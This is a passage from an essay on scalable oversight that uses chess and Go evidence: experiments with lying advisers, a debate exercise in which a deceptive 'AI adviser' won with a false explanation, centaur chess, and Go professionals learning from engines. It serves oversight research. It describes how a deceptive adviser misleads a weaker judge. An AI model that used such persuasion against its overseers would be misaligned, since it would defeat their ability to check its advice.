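Alex concentrated on judging moves and did not try to test the advisers. He took agreement among all three as a strong sign, and avoided risky positions even when most of the advisers recommended one. He thought the advice improved his play, because he could recognise good moves that he would not have found himself. This is some evidence that a weaker player can use advice without knowing who is honest, though in this game the liars mostly gave good advice and the opponent played badly.

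Game 2 went worse. Max was unfamiliar with chess notation, the letters and numbers that players use to name moves. On move 2 he made a bishop move that none of the advisers had suggested, probably because of a misunderstanding, and on move 15 he moved the wrong pawn. On move 17 Conor strongly recommended exchanging queens, but Max took Blake and Henri's advice to move a knight.

By move 22, Max's knight could capture a rook. Blake told him to take it, but Conor insisted that this was a horrible blunder. Max was short of time and took the rook at once. White's queen then captured Max's queen, which the knight no longer protected, and White checkmated him on move 34. Max could have exchanged queens first and taken the rook afterwards. Blake's suggestion was tempting because it won a valuable piece immediately, while Conor had to get Max to see White's reply before Max ran out of time.

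Max was better than Alex at identifying the liars, but Max lost and Alex won. Max said after the game that he had been sure Blake was lying, although he may have become sure only after losing his queen. He had not understood that there were two liars, but when Zane told him, he named Henri as the other. Knowing who is lying helps only if the player knows it in time and can still find a good move.

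### Was the second game a fair test?

Zane listed the short time limit and Max's confusion about notation as flaws in the experiment. A commenter objected that both belonged there, because people who ask a stronger AI system for help will also be confused about what is going on and won't have time to work everything out.

Another commenter accepted this point about time but not about notation. A beginner who kept mixing up moves would probably lose even with three honest advisers, so observers would learn little about deception from the loss. This commenter compared using such a beginner to giving a hard programming task to a grandmother who had never written code, which nobody would do with an important problem. The first commenter replied that today's researchers may understand the important parts of AI alignment about as well as the grandmother understands programming. If so, preventing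 basic errors is part of the advisers' job, and an experiment should test whether they can.

Conor and Zane did explain some notation during the game. The first commenter also pointed out that an honest adviser might want to stop for a lesson but fear that the player would see it as a trick. If distrust keeps an honest adviser from clearing up a simple misunderstanding, then having liars in the group makes honest advice less useful.

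The disagreement is partly about what the game was supposed to measure. Confusion and haste belong in a test of whether a beginner can get useful help from advisers who may be lying, but they make it hard to tell how much harm the liars do. Max could play some games with three honest advisers and others with none, under the same time limit. Losing with three honest advisers would point to confusion or haste, and winning only with them would point to deception. On move 22, at least, the notation didn't confuse Max, who understood the suggestion and had heard the objection but had too little time to compare them.

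Zane was more worried that Max could not follow analysis beyond a move or two. The advisers therefore argued about general strategy, where Conor found it harder to justify his suggestions and where a liar can appeal to principles as easily as an honest adviser can.

Zane never organised a third game, and two games are far too few to estimate how often a player would win. If both players had the same chance of winning, one win in two games would give a 95% confidence interval for that chance of about 1% to 99%. If advice raised a player's share of wins from 50% to 65%, an experiment would need about 170 games with advisers and 170 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The games are more useful as examples of how deception can succeed or fail.

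### A false explanation that won

*AI debate* (Willis, 2023) used single positions, which take less time than whole games. Willis posted two positions on LessWrong and invited readers to choose between moves recommended by imaginary AI advisers, one honest and one deceptive. Willis wrote the arguments for both advisers. In the second position, readers could also question them.

White was to move and had a pawn on g4 that Black could capture. Adviser C, who was honest, recommended moving the h-pawn one square, to h3, to protect the g4 pawn. White could then prepare an attack slowly. Adviser D, who was lying, recommended moving the h-pawn two squares, to h4, and attacking at once.

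D had to explain why White could leave the g4 pawn unprotected. D argued that if Black took it, White could give check with the bishop on h7 and then with the knight on g6. Black's king would take the bishop, and the knight would take a rook with check and then a bishop. White would end up with a rook for a knight, which is normally a clear gain.

A reader with an estimated Chess.com rating of about 1450 questioned both advisers. The reader asked D about several other replies, including whether Black's queen could take the h4 pawn, and got plausible answers. The reader then bluffed, telling both advisers that neither could be trusted and asking them to choose between two other moves, one of which was a king move.

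C's answer to the bluff came close to exposing D. C explained that after the king move, Black could take the g4 pawn and allow the same sequence of checks and captures. White would have a rook against a knight and a pawn, but Black would be slightly better because the blocked position suited the knight and limited White's rooks. D's case for h4 depended on this sequence being good for White. The reader didn't notice that C's answer counted against D's case, chose h4, and put 75% confidence in D.

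The engine scored h3 at +2 pawns for White and h4 at −2. On the Lichess scale, those are win rates of about 68% and 32%. Both moves from the bluff scored zero, so the reader would have done better to reject both advisers and play one of those moves.

D described the captures accurately but falsely claimed that White would be better afterwards, which the reader could not check. Even after seeing the engine's verdict and looking six moves ahead for each side, the reader could not see why Black was winning. Willis thought that asking C about D's sequence would have revealed the disagreement, though the reader would still have had to decide whom to believe. The reader thought finding the mistake would have taken at least two more questions.

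In the first position, where readers could not ask questions, the two recommended moves were closer in quality. Three of the five readers who gave a preference, including the strongest, who was rated 2100, chose the deceptive adviser's move. One of the other two was guessing how Willis had picked the position.

The last reader, rated about 1400, leaned towards the honest adviser in both positions because the deceptive ones had left out replies the opponent could make. But the reader who was later fooled by D had used a similar test on the first position and reached the wrong answer. The honest adviser's analysis had seemed deceptive because it left out a strong move this reader had spotted. Honest advisers also leave things out, especially when they are trying to be brief.

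This was an informal exercise, and one person writing for both sides can't reproduce a contest between independent advisers. But it shows a difficulty for debate in chess, where the judge can already see the whole board and needs help with calculation. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier experiments outside chess, in which debate could beat a single adviser by bringing out evidence from a text the judge couldn't see, but had smaller advantages in mathematics, coding and logic.

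### Explanations from honest engines

Controlled experiments have tested whether explanations help people learn from a strong engine, but the engine in these experiments was always honest. In *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*, Das and Chernova (2020) had 60 non-expert players practise short endings on three consecutive days. One group got no help, and a second saw the best move highlighted on the board. A third saw the highlighted move and got reasons that a program had taken from Stockfish's evaluation. A fourth got all of this plus simple facts that a human teacher would mention, such as an immediate capture, check or checkmate.

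Each day the participants played three games without help, three with whatever help their group was assigned, and three more without help. In the unaided games, players who had seen only the highlighted moves did not do significantly better than players who never got help. Players who got the fullest explanations won significantly more than both of these groups. They did not do significantly better than the group whose reasons came from Stockfish alone, so the experiment doesn't show that the added facts helped.

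The method would be harder to use today because it turned parts of Stockfish's hand-coded evaluation into sentences, and Stockfish has since dropped that evaluation.

People may also misjudge whether an explanation has taught them anything. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) gave online workers chess puzzles about two basic tactics. When a participant made a wrong move, the program recommended the right one. Some participants got no explanation, some got an empty one, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and some got a useful one, for example that a pawn would attack the king and a rook at once.

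Participants then solved puzzles without help. From practice to test, the average score fell by 21% in the group given empty explanations and by 7% in the group given none, and rose by 2% in the group given useful ones. The group given useful explanations scored significantly better on the test than the group given empty ones, but not significantly better than the group given none. Yet the groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were or how much they thought the program had explained. Shymanski and colleagues had to discard many unfinished or careless attempts, leaving 70 people in the test, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain.

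No explanation in either experiment was deliberately false. But if people can't tell an empty explanation from a useful one, asking them whether an adviser's reasons were convincing is a poor way to judge those reasons.

### Depending too much on advice

Stefanos Poulidis of the business school INSEAD and colleagues ran a longer trial, a 12-week home training programme for 216 chess-club members, about half of them aged 18 or younger (Glessmer, 2026, *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*). Participants played against an engine adjusted to their own level. Both groups in the trial received automatic tips at critical positions, but one group could also ask the program to reveal the move (Poulidis, *Research platform overview*).

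Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* reports that the group that could ask for moves improved by 30%, while the other group improved by 64%. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On-Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* adds that players with moves on demand did better during the training games but substantially worse when tested without help. The advice was good, and following it would have been right if the goal had been to win the training games. But the players who could ask for it learned less, which matters for an overseer who will one day have to check the adviser's work.

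The trial measures dependence on good advice, so it can't show how often people would follow bad advice. Max's capture of the rook and the choice of h4 in Willis's debate are examples of people following bad advice, but they are only two decisions.

### Making too little use of advice

People also refuse good advice, or don't ask for it when it would help them most. Alex rejected Zane's sound pawn advance because it looked like a trick. Riedl and Bogert's *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity* found that 52,000 players on an online chess platform were far more likely to ask for an engine's feedback after a success than after a failure. Feedback on failures improved their later play, while feedback on successes made it worse. An overseer with the same habit would check the decisions that went well instead of the failures.

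Players also treat advice cautiously in Diplomacy, a board game where they negotiate alliances and can break their promises. *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024) reports that even novices did not blindly follow an AI adviser's suggestions. Caution protects a player from a dishonest adviser but wastes some of the help from an honest one. *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) reports both effects in a chess team of AI agents. A warning about possible liars weakened the team's play when every member was honest and improved it when one was lying.

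## Human and engine teams in freestyle and correspondence chess

Alex and Max had to take advice from people who might be lying. Many other chess players have chosen their own engines and run them on their own computers. In these partnerships, which players call centaurs, the engines analyse and the human chooses the move. Engine advice can be wrong but isn't meant to mislead, so centaur games show how much a weaker player can add when deception is not a concern.

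### From Advanced Chess to freestyle

Kasparov tried pairing players with engines in León, Spain, in 1998, a year after he lost to Deep Blue. He and Veselin Topalov, a Bulgarian grandmaster, each had a PC beside the board, in a format they called Advanced Chess. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid games without computers. With computers they drew 3–3. Kasparov (2010) explains in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that the engines handled tactics for both players, which cancelled his advantage in calculation. Six games are weak evidence, especially since the players had little time to consult their machines.

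In 2005 the chess server Playchess opened the format to everyone with a "freestyle" tournament. Entrants could play alone, let an engine play alone, or team up with any people and programs they liked. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight of these events, known as the PAL/CSS tournaments, up to 2008. According to Kasparov, teams of humans and machines dominated the first one, and the chess supercomputer Hydra was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop.

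The winners, though, were two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, rated 1685 and 1398 on the US Chess Federation scale. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), they used three computers and four engines, and in the final they beat a Russian grandmaster and his colleague, who was rated above 2600, by 2.5 to 1.5. Some people suspected Kasparov of secretly helping them, which he denied.

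Kasparov concluded that a weak human with a machine and a "better process" could beat a strong computer alone, or a strong human with a machine and an "inferior process". In an interview with Communications of the ACM, he extended the claim to every field where people work with machines.

One tournament is limited evidence for this conclusion. The amateurs won the final by a single game, and the teams' hardware and engines were not standardized, so crediting the win to "process" is Kasparov's interpretation. But the win was probably not a fluke. In 2007 the same team advanced from a field of 131 entrants to the ten-team final of the fifth event, where it shared fifth place.

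### What the human did at each move

After that final, Nickel's *Freestyle Chess* (2007) collected the finalists' accounts of how they worked. The winner, Dagh Nielsen, was a Danish club player rated 2163. That rating would have put him in the weakest group in the five-second test by Chassy and colleagues.

Nielsen ran two copies of the engine Rybka. One ran on a borrowed four-core computer and showed only its best line, which let it search as deeply as possible. The other ran on his own slower machine and listed the best two, three or four moves with their evaluations. He had little to decide if one move was far ahead of the rest, but if several were close, each might be worth checking.

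To check a move, the human plays it on the analysis board and lets the engine search from there, so the whole search goes to a move the engine might otherwise have pruned. Suppose engine A ranks a knight move first and engine B ranks a pawn advance first. The human plays the knight move on B's board. If B's evaluation rises to match A's, B had probably underrated the move. If B finds a strong reply, the human can play that reply on A's board and see whether A's evaluation falls. The human can thus settle the disagreement by comparing evaluations, without knowing which move is better.

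The clock limits how often a player can do this. The slower freestyle events gave each side 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, which averages two minutes a move over a 60-move game. A player who spent ten minutes on one disagreement had to save that time on other moves, usually ones where the choice was obvious.

Teams differed in how many engines they used. The Czech team Etaoin Shrdlu, which shared third place, used about five. Nielsen used only Rybka because he thought it more important to know which kinds of line an engine neglects and which positions it misjudges. He doubted that a second or third engine would add much once he had learned these weaknesses.

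Besides these jobs, centaurs sometimes overruled an engine on chess grounds, rejecting its move because they understood the position better. Nielsen adjusted for positions that Rybka tended to misjudge. Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster who played in the same final, thought a player still had to work out their own plan, and he ranked opening preparation and chess knowledge above hardware and software.

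The results only partly support that ranking. Anson Williams, who led the team that finished second, had no rating in ordinary chess. Yingheng Chen, who helped with the analysis, had learned to do so mainly from being around computer chess. The Ukrainian grandmaster Yuri Solodovnichenko came ninth out of ten, though a slower computer put him at a disadvantage. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* describes the human's usual job as deciding which program to follow when programs disagreed, rather than adding chess judgement.

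Humans also contributed by preparing before the game. Two finalists had qualified by letting an engine play alone, but both switched to centaur play for the final. Nickel thought they switched because they expected opponents to prepare special opening lines against Rybka playing on its own. One shared third place and the other finished last.

### Freestyle games compared with games between engines

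Tournament placings depend on who entered, so Regan compared the quality of the moves. His *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares 850 performances from the PAL/CSS events, each with at least 100 moves, with 849 performances by engines from the same years. Half the engine performances came from computer championships and half from CEGT, a series of long matches between engines.

Regan analysed every game with the engine Stockfish 4 and used three measures. The first was the percentage of moves that matched Stockfish's choice, which is also the basis of his screening for engine help. The second was the average error per move, or how much worse the played move was than Stockfish's choice. The third was the same error scaled down in lopsided positions, where both humans and engines make larger errors. He left out positions in which one side was more than three pawns ahead.

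Freestyle teams took 8 of the top 10 places on move-matching, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. The teams would have taken about half if the two groups had been equally good. But they took slightly less than half on both error measures. So the teams chose Stockfish's move more often than engines did, but their moves were not clearly better by Stockfish's evaluation.

The way centaurs worked might explain this. A team that consults several engines and plays the move they agree on will tend to choose the same move as any other engine, including one built later. But its average error may not fall if the rejected moves were nearly as good.

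Thinking time could also explain it. The CEGT engines took most of the top places on the error measures, even compared with other computer events. They had 180 minutes for the first 60 moves, while a freestyle team had between 75 and 120. The freestyle teams might have led on all three measures with equal time.

Other differences are harder to correct for. Regan's data do not separate a team's skill from its hardware, and entrants could let an engine play alone, so some of the "freestyle" performances were probably by engines alone. Counting places in the top 100 also favours the group whose performances vary more in quality. If freestyle teams ranged from excellent to poor while engines were all fairly good, the teams could fill the top places without being better on average.

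Regan did remove one bias from an earlier version of his study by replacing Rybka 3 with Stockfish 4 as the engine used to judge the games. Many teams had consulted older versions of Rybka while playing. Stockfish 4 came out in 2013, and only an ancestor of it existed when the freestyle events took place.

The hardware problem showed up during the events themselves. In June 2007, a copy of Rybka running on 32 processors without a human partner won the qualifying stage of the sixth tournament, as Nickel reported in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*. It came sixth in the final, according to Nickel's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (2007). Vasik Rajlich, who programmed Rybka, won the tournament with his wife Iweta. His win shows that a large computer did not guarantee first place, but few overseers will know a system as well as he knew Rybka.

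### Chess skill and skill with engines

*Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) tested whether good chess players are also good at centaur chess. It followed 112 people who had played in ordinary tournaments and in centaur or engine-only events between 2000 and 2017. In the engine-only events, the human chose and tuned the program beforehand but did not pick the moves.

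In ordinary games, an extra 183 rating points raised a player's chance of winning by about 22 percentage points. In centaur games, a player's own rating had no detectable effect on winning and only a tiny effect on avoiding losses. Krakowski and colleagues found no sign that the engine's rating mattered either, probably because every player could get a strong engine.

The researchers then calculated a separate rating from each person's earlier results with engines. An increase of one standard deviation in this rating raised the chance of winning a centaur game by 7.6 percentage points, and the rating was unrelated to ordinary chess strength. Both findings support part of Kasparov's claim, since some people were consistently better at working with engines.

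What made them better is less clear. Their advantage remained after Krakowski and colleagues controlled for the number of games each player had played with engines, so it was not just practice. But they did not control for computing power, and someone with a faster computer than their rivals would also have had better results year after year.

More games were already ending in draws, which left less room for any such skill to affect results. Among these players, 39% of ordinary games ended in a draw, compared with 54% of centaur games and 77% of engine-only games.

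### A model of a team and its manager

Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, used a simulation to study the choice between advisers on its own. Their team consisted of Leela and a version of Maia that imitates players rated about 1900. Neither searched ahead. When they agreed on a move, the team played it, and when they disagreed, a third program called the manager chose one of the two moves. The team played 1,000 games against a weakened Stockfish, scoring a point for a win and half a point for a draw.

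| Who chose the moves | Average score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.352 |
| Maia alone | 0.400 |
| Team managed by Stockfish, looking one move ahead | 0.478 |
| Team managed by Stockfish, best result with deeper search | 0.501 |
| Team managed by a network that learned whom to trust | 0.544 |
| Team managed by an "oracle" that tried out both moves | 0.799 |

Every manager in the table produced a team that was better than either member. With a manager that chose at random, the team scored between the two members' own results, so the gain came from how the managers chose when to follow each player.

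Making the manager stronger at chess helped very little. At its deepest setting, Stockfish would have scored 0.942 if it had played the games itself, but the teams it managed never scored above 0.501. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that this is because Stockfish rates a move as if it would also play the moves that follow, when in the team Maia and Leela had to play them.

The trained manager could not play chess. To train it, the researchers took positions where Maia and Leela disagreed and had the team finish the game twice, once from each player's move. The network then learned to predict from the position which player to follow, without being given their proposed moves. The manager's lead over the one-move version of Stockfish was statistically significant. Its lead over the best version was borderline, at least 1.9 standard errors depending on the number of draws.

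The network learned some chess. Nobody had taught it how the pieces move, but it gave more weight to pieces under attack than to safe ones. Shoresh and Loewenstein conclude that a manager needs some knowledge of the subject, though not more than the team members have. They found no simple rule in the network's choices. Features such as the number of pieces left or the pawn structure barely distinguished the positions where it chose Maia from those where it chose Leela.

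These results were for two team members of nearly equal strength. The researchers then kept Maia the same and replaced Leela with three successively stronger versions, using a stronger opponent each time. With the first version, both kinds of manager still improved on Leela alone, and this time Stockfish did better than the trained network. With the two strongest versions, neither manager improved on Leela alone.

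The oracle still benefited from Maia's moves, even when Leela was far stronger. It chose them only rarely, so Maia apparently offered a few very valuable moves among many poor ones. No real manager could copy the oracle, which played each game forward using the opponent's actual replies. But the result suggests one reason human input may stop helping as engines improve, which is that nobody can tell when the human has the right idea, even if the human still sometimes does.

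The simulation involved no people, and a human working with engines can do more than choose between two finished proposals. The simulation's trained manager also had the results of many completed games to learn from. An overseer can learn which AI system to trust in the same way only if someone eventually finds out whose advice was right. A chess game provides that feedback within an afternoon, but the results of a company's ten-year plan come too late to be much use.

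### Correspondence chess, where engines are legal

Freestyle tournaments have become rare, but correspondence chess is a similar kind of competition. Players exchange moves over months or years, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them use engines. With so much time for each move, a careful human ought to have the best chance of adding something in this format.

Before engines, the best correspondence players won by wide margins, unlike in the latest finals. Hans Berliner won the fifth world correspondence championship in 1968 with 14 points out of 16, three points ahead of the runner-up (Silver, 2022, *Jon Edwards wins the 32nd World Correspondence Championship*).

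| Final | Dates | Games finished | Draws | Decisive games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 136 | 119 | 17, about 13 of them lost by the player who came last |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 136 | 126 | 10, all because one player died |
| 34th | From December 2024 | About 57 of 105 by August 2026 | All | None |

MercerMe's *Hopewell resident is correspondence chess champ* reports that four players tied on nine points in the 32nd final and that Jon Edwards of the United States won the title on a tie-break. Edwards won two games and drew 14. Apart from the player in last place, nobody won or lost more than two games. A poster in the US Chess forum thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion* ran a couple of the last-placed player's losses through Stockfish and found the final positions level, so he may have given up for reasons unrelated to chess.

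No game in the 33rd final was won through play. Aleksandr Dronov, a former champion, died during the event, and ten opponents received wins against him. Those ten drew all their other games and shared the title, while the other six drew every game, including the one against Dronov, and did not share it. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, calls the outcome "perhaps paradoxical". The ICCF started the next final with 15 players because it could not find 17 who were qualified and willing. By August 2026 just over half the games in that final had finished, "unfortunately all in draws", as Tani (2026) put it in that year's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*.

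A run of 126 draws limits how much the finalists can have differed in strength. If more than about 2.4% of such games had a winner, a run that long would happen less than 5% of the time. At that rate, even a player who won every decisive game would score only 0.512 per game, an advantage of about eight Elo points. The 34th final also suggests a small difference, but its unfinished games may include the most difficult ones.

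### Whether the human still adds anything

Edwards (2023), in *Human Champion of Computer Chess*, writes that the new opening moves and long manoeuvres in his games were "computer checked but human inspired and directed". He considers engines weak at long-term planning when the pawns are locked and the structure can't easily change. An engine's search might show no progress in such a position because the plan takes more moves to produce results than the engine can search, while a person can imagine the position they want and work towards it. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* similarly describes work on openings as joint research by human and engine.

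His results in the championship are poor evidence for this. The Spectator reports that he spent thousands of hours trying to win one game and failed. In one of the two games he won, his opponent moved the king and left a knight to be captured for nothing. Posters in the TalkChess thread *32nd World Correspondence Champion is an American* (CornfedForever, 2022) put this down to a clerical error, such as entering the wrong move. His other win was against the player who came last. Silver, who admires Edwards, also thinks technical issues decided the title more than pure skill.

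Some evidence suggests that following an engine is enough. The chess blogger Tartajubow (2025) tried an engine in correspondence play and drew two games against an international master. Two draws prove little, but we would expect them if the human's contribution had become negligible.

However, the draws don't prove that humans no longer add anything. If good play by both sides leads to a draw, an expert and a beginner who each use an engine may both draw nearly every game, even if the expert's moves are better. The finals also compare experienced humans only with each other, and all of them could be adding the same amount.

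A finer scoring system might reveal some differences between players. Nickel (2025) explains in *Not all draws are the same* that about 98% of games in many events now end in draws, too many for the usual tie-breaks to work. In November 2025 the ICCF began testing a system devised by Venceslav Rutar in a tournament with 13 strong players. When a game is drawn, a player who is ahead in material gets three points and the opponent gets one. But this changes what the players are aiming for, so it won't show who would have been better at ordinary chess.

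Another objection is that more computing power could replace whatever the human still adds. When a centaur checks a move the engine neglected, an engine with ten times the hardware might have found that move unaided. The 32-processor Rybka's sixth place is weak evidence that this wasn't so in 2007. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) describes a much later event in which 30 entrants chose their own programs and hardware, but the results don't settle the question. Anson Williams's team won, seven years after finishing second in the fifth PAL/CSS final, according to Nickel's *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*, which suggests lasting skill. But *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* reports that Alcala, the runner-up, worked alone with three engines on rented servers with up to 24 cores, so computing power may have helped a lot too.

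A match between an experienced centaur and a beginner who always plays the engine's first choice could settle this, if both had the same engines and hardware. The games would start from slightly unbalanced positions to reduce draws, and each player would play both sides of each position. If the centaur won, the organisers could repeat the match, giving the beginner more hardware each time, until the advantage disappeared. The added hardware would measure the human's contribution in computing power.

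The freestyle years are somewhat encouraging for oversight. People who judged individual moves less well than their engines still improved the result, or at least competed with stronger players, by choosing which positions to analyze further and which program to trust. An overseer could similarly ask several AI systems the same question and investigate where their answers differ. This fails if the systems all make the same mistake or if they lie, which chess engines never do.

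The human's advantage also may not last. In November 2013, Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for* rated a human with an engine above an engine alone, provided the human knew what he was doing, but suggested that a turning point might be near. By February 2024, the same blog described the human's old job of switching between engines as obsolete, because engines had for years been too strong for a person to gain anything by it. Switching had become useful again because newer engines differ more from each other, but a program now does it. Researchers at DeepMind combined up to ten versions of AlphaZero, each trained to play differently, into a system that turns to another version when one gets stuck, and it played better than AlphaZero alone.

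## What Go professionals learned from engines after AlphaGo

An overseer who can't improve an engine's play might still learn to judge that play better by studying it. Go professionals have studied engines for years. The rules forbid using engines during professional games, so if the players' moves improve, they must have learned something beforehand.

DeepMind published an article about AlphaGo in 2016 but did not release the program. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) dates the change in professional training to February 2017, when an update to the public Go program Leela made it stronger than any human. Its successor, Leela Zero, came out a few months later, and South Korea's national team trained with it. These programs show several good moves for any position, with the win rate after each and the likely replies.

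### How much the moves improved

The longest record comes from Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*. They analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game because earlier work had found most of the learning there. They scored each move by comparing the win rate after it with the win rate after KataGo's choice in the same position, then subtracting the difference from 100. If KataGo's move leads to a win rate of 52% and the professional's to 49%, the professional scores 97. KataGo simulated 10,000 game patterns for each move, or 58 billion in all.

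The researchers adjusted for differences between players, so that a change in who was playing would not look like an improvement in play. The quality of play stayed nearly flat for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. Most types of move improved by about 0.6 points of win rate. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so these gains add up to about 18 points.

Choi and colleagues used Leela Zero to score the first 30 moves of 24,973 games from 2015 to 2019, a total of 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals. Before February 2017, a professional's move was on average 2.47 percentage points worse than Leela Zero's choice. Afterwards the gap was 0.756 points smaller. When the researchers let the effect build up over time, the gain was about 0.2 points in the first full quarter after Leela's update and 1.3 points by the end of 2019. We would expect a gradual rise like this if professionals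 improved through study. Moves at least ten points worse than Leela Zero's choice became about a third less common.

Practice against a computer did not by itself improve professionals' play. Choi and colleagues found no improvement after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a program much weaker than the best professionals.

The remaining gap is large. Suppose a professional starts level against an opponent who always plays Leela Zero's choice, and loses 2.47 percentage points of win rate on each of 15 moves. By move 30, the professional's win rate is about 13%, or about 24% with the average improvement after 2017. These figures are rough, because a player who is already losing has less win rate left to lose, but in both cases the engine is far ahead before the middle of the game.

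Nearly every professional had access to a strong engine from 2017 on, so neither study has a comparison group without one. Choi and colleagues compared players who probably used engines more with those who probably used them less. Professionals under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older ones, although the two groups had followed similar trends before. Players in China and South Korea improved more than players in Japan, where no AlphaGo match took place and people searched for AlphaGo far less. The older and Japanese players also had access to engines, so these differences probably understate the effect of studying with one. Gains were slightly larger among the weakest professionals than among the strongest.

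### Leaving the known openings

Professionals also began to depart from tradition earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence not already in the archive. If the first nine moves had occurred in an earlier game but the tenth had never followed them, move 10 is the novel move. Its novelty score is 60 minus the move number, here 50. Scores fell for decades, as expected when a growing archive contains more and more sequences, but they jumped after 2016 and 2017.

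The quality of these novel moves also changed. The table shows their average quality in points of win rate, relative to all other moves before superhuman engines arrived.

| | Before superhuman engines | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

Novel moves used to be 0.61 points worse than other moves and are now only about 0.09 points worse. Professionals usually gave something up by leaving the known openings in 2010, but almost nothing by 2020. Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* reports that novel moves overtook familiar ones, but the regression shows only that they improved more than familiar moves did. Novel moves are now better than the average move was before AlphaGo, which is still a considerable change.

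Shin and colleagues suggest that engines encouraged players to explore, and that exploring improved their decisions. They leave open whether exploring caused the improvement. Players who studied engines may simply have become both bolder and more accurate.

### Memorised lines or better judgement

How the professionals improved matters for oversight, because someone who has memorised an engine's answers can recognise a bad move only in positions they have already looked up. Shin and colleagues ran several tests to see whether memorisation could explain the gains.

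The researchers first discarded the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves showed a similar rise in quality, so players were not just copying KataGo's top moves. But a professional could have memorised a move from Leela Zero, or an engine's second choice, and this test would count it as the player's own idea.

Another test looked at how players replied when an opponent departed from the engine's preferred moves. If Black and White each make the move KataGo would have chosen, and Black then plays something else, White can't reply from a memorised sequence of best moves. These replies improved too. That improvement is harder to explain by memorisation, although players can also look up how to answer common mistakes, since the programs show the best reply to any move.

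The researchers then divided the games into blocks of ten moves. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that was new to the archive, yet moves 21 to 50 also improved. This is the best evidence that the learning carried over to new positions, but it isn't conclusive, because a Go board can be new as a whole while one corner exactly matches a position the player prepared.

Finally, they added 600,000 moves from games between engines to the archive, dated just before the change. If professionals had been copying new moves from engine games, many of those moves should have stopped counting as novel. The trend hardly changed. However, the added games are only a small sample of what players could have seen at home.

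Choi and colleagues have no comparable test. They show that players matched Leela Zero's moves more often after 2017. The extra improvement among younger players was largest for matches with its first choice (3.1 percentage points) and smaller for matches with any of its top five (1.8 points). They take this as proof that the players learned from engines. It probably is, but memorised openings would produce the same pattern. The improvement was also greatest when two young players met, who would both know the same engine lines and could follow them for longer.

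The figures suggest that less of the learning carried over to later moves. The extra improvement among younger players averaged 0.203 points a move over the first 30 moves, but 0.050 points a move over the first 180. Multiplying by the number of moves gives totals of about 6.1 and 9.0 points, so roughly two thirds of the extra improvement came in the first 30 moves. Each later move contributed about 0.02 points, a tenth of the early figure. The calculation is approximate because the two estimates come from separate regressions and some games end before move 180.

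Choi and colleagues think that engines help most at the start of the game because players are least certain what to do then. Repetition could explain the pattern equally well. The same openings come up often, so players get to use what they have studied, while a position from move 120 will probably never recur. The two studies suggest that professionals did learn something general, but that it helps most in positions close to those they have studied.

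Research on chess confirms that the best players have improved. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, 2024) finds that they got markedly better in the late 1990s, with personal computers and the internet, and again in the late 2010s, when engines based on neural networks arrived. Ratings can hide such changes, since nobody's rating moves if everybody improves equally. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (Ben-Moshe and Genesove, 2026) avoids this problem by measuring how often games between players with given ratings end in a draw or a win for either side. After the Covid pandemic, these results resembled those of higher-rated players before it, and the gain was larger at lower ratings. But the result of a game doesn't show whether the winner had better preparation or better judgement in a new position. A more direct test would use positions that no opening study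 could have covered, but nobody appears to have run one with Go professionals.

### Teaching grandmasters ideas from inside AlphaZero

The professionals in these studies chose for themselves what to learn from an engine. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues instead searched AlphaZero's network for chess ideas missing from human games, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best players, including world champions (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

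When the network processes a position, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues assume that a concept corresponds to a weighted sum of these numbers, and that a high total means the concept is strongly present. To find the weights, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it rejected. If AlphaZero prefers a line because it contains more of some concept, the total should be at least as high at every step:

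v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every step t.

Here v is the list of weights, and z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) are the layer's values after t moves of the preferred line and a rejected one. For a concept that AlphaZero plays to reduce, such as a threat from the opponent, the researchers reversed the inequality. Many sets of weights satisfy these conditions, so they chose the set with the smallest total size, which leaves most of the weights at zero. They used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves, which made them more likely to find ideas AlphaZero had learned late in training.

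Most of the candidates were useless, and the researchers filtered them in two steps:

- **Teachability.** They took an early copy of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of a concept's positions. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others, with random positions for comparison. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts.
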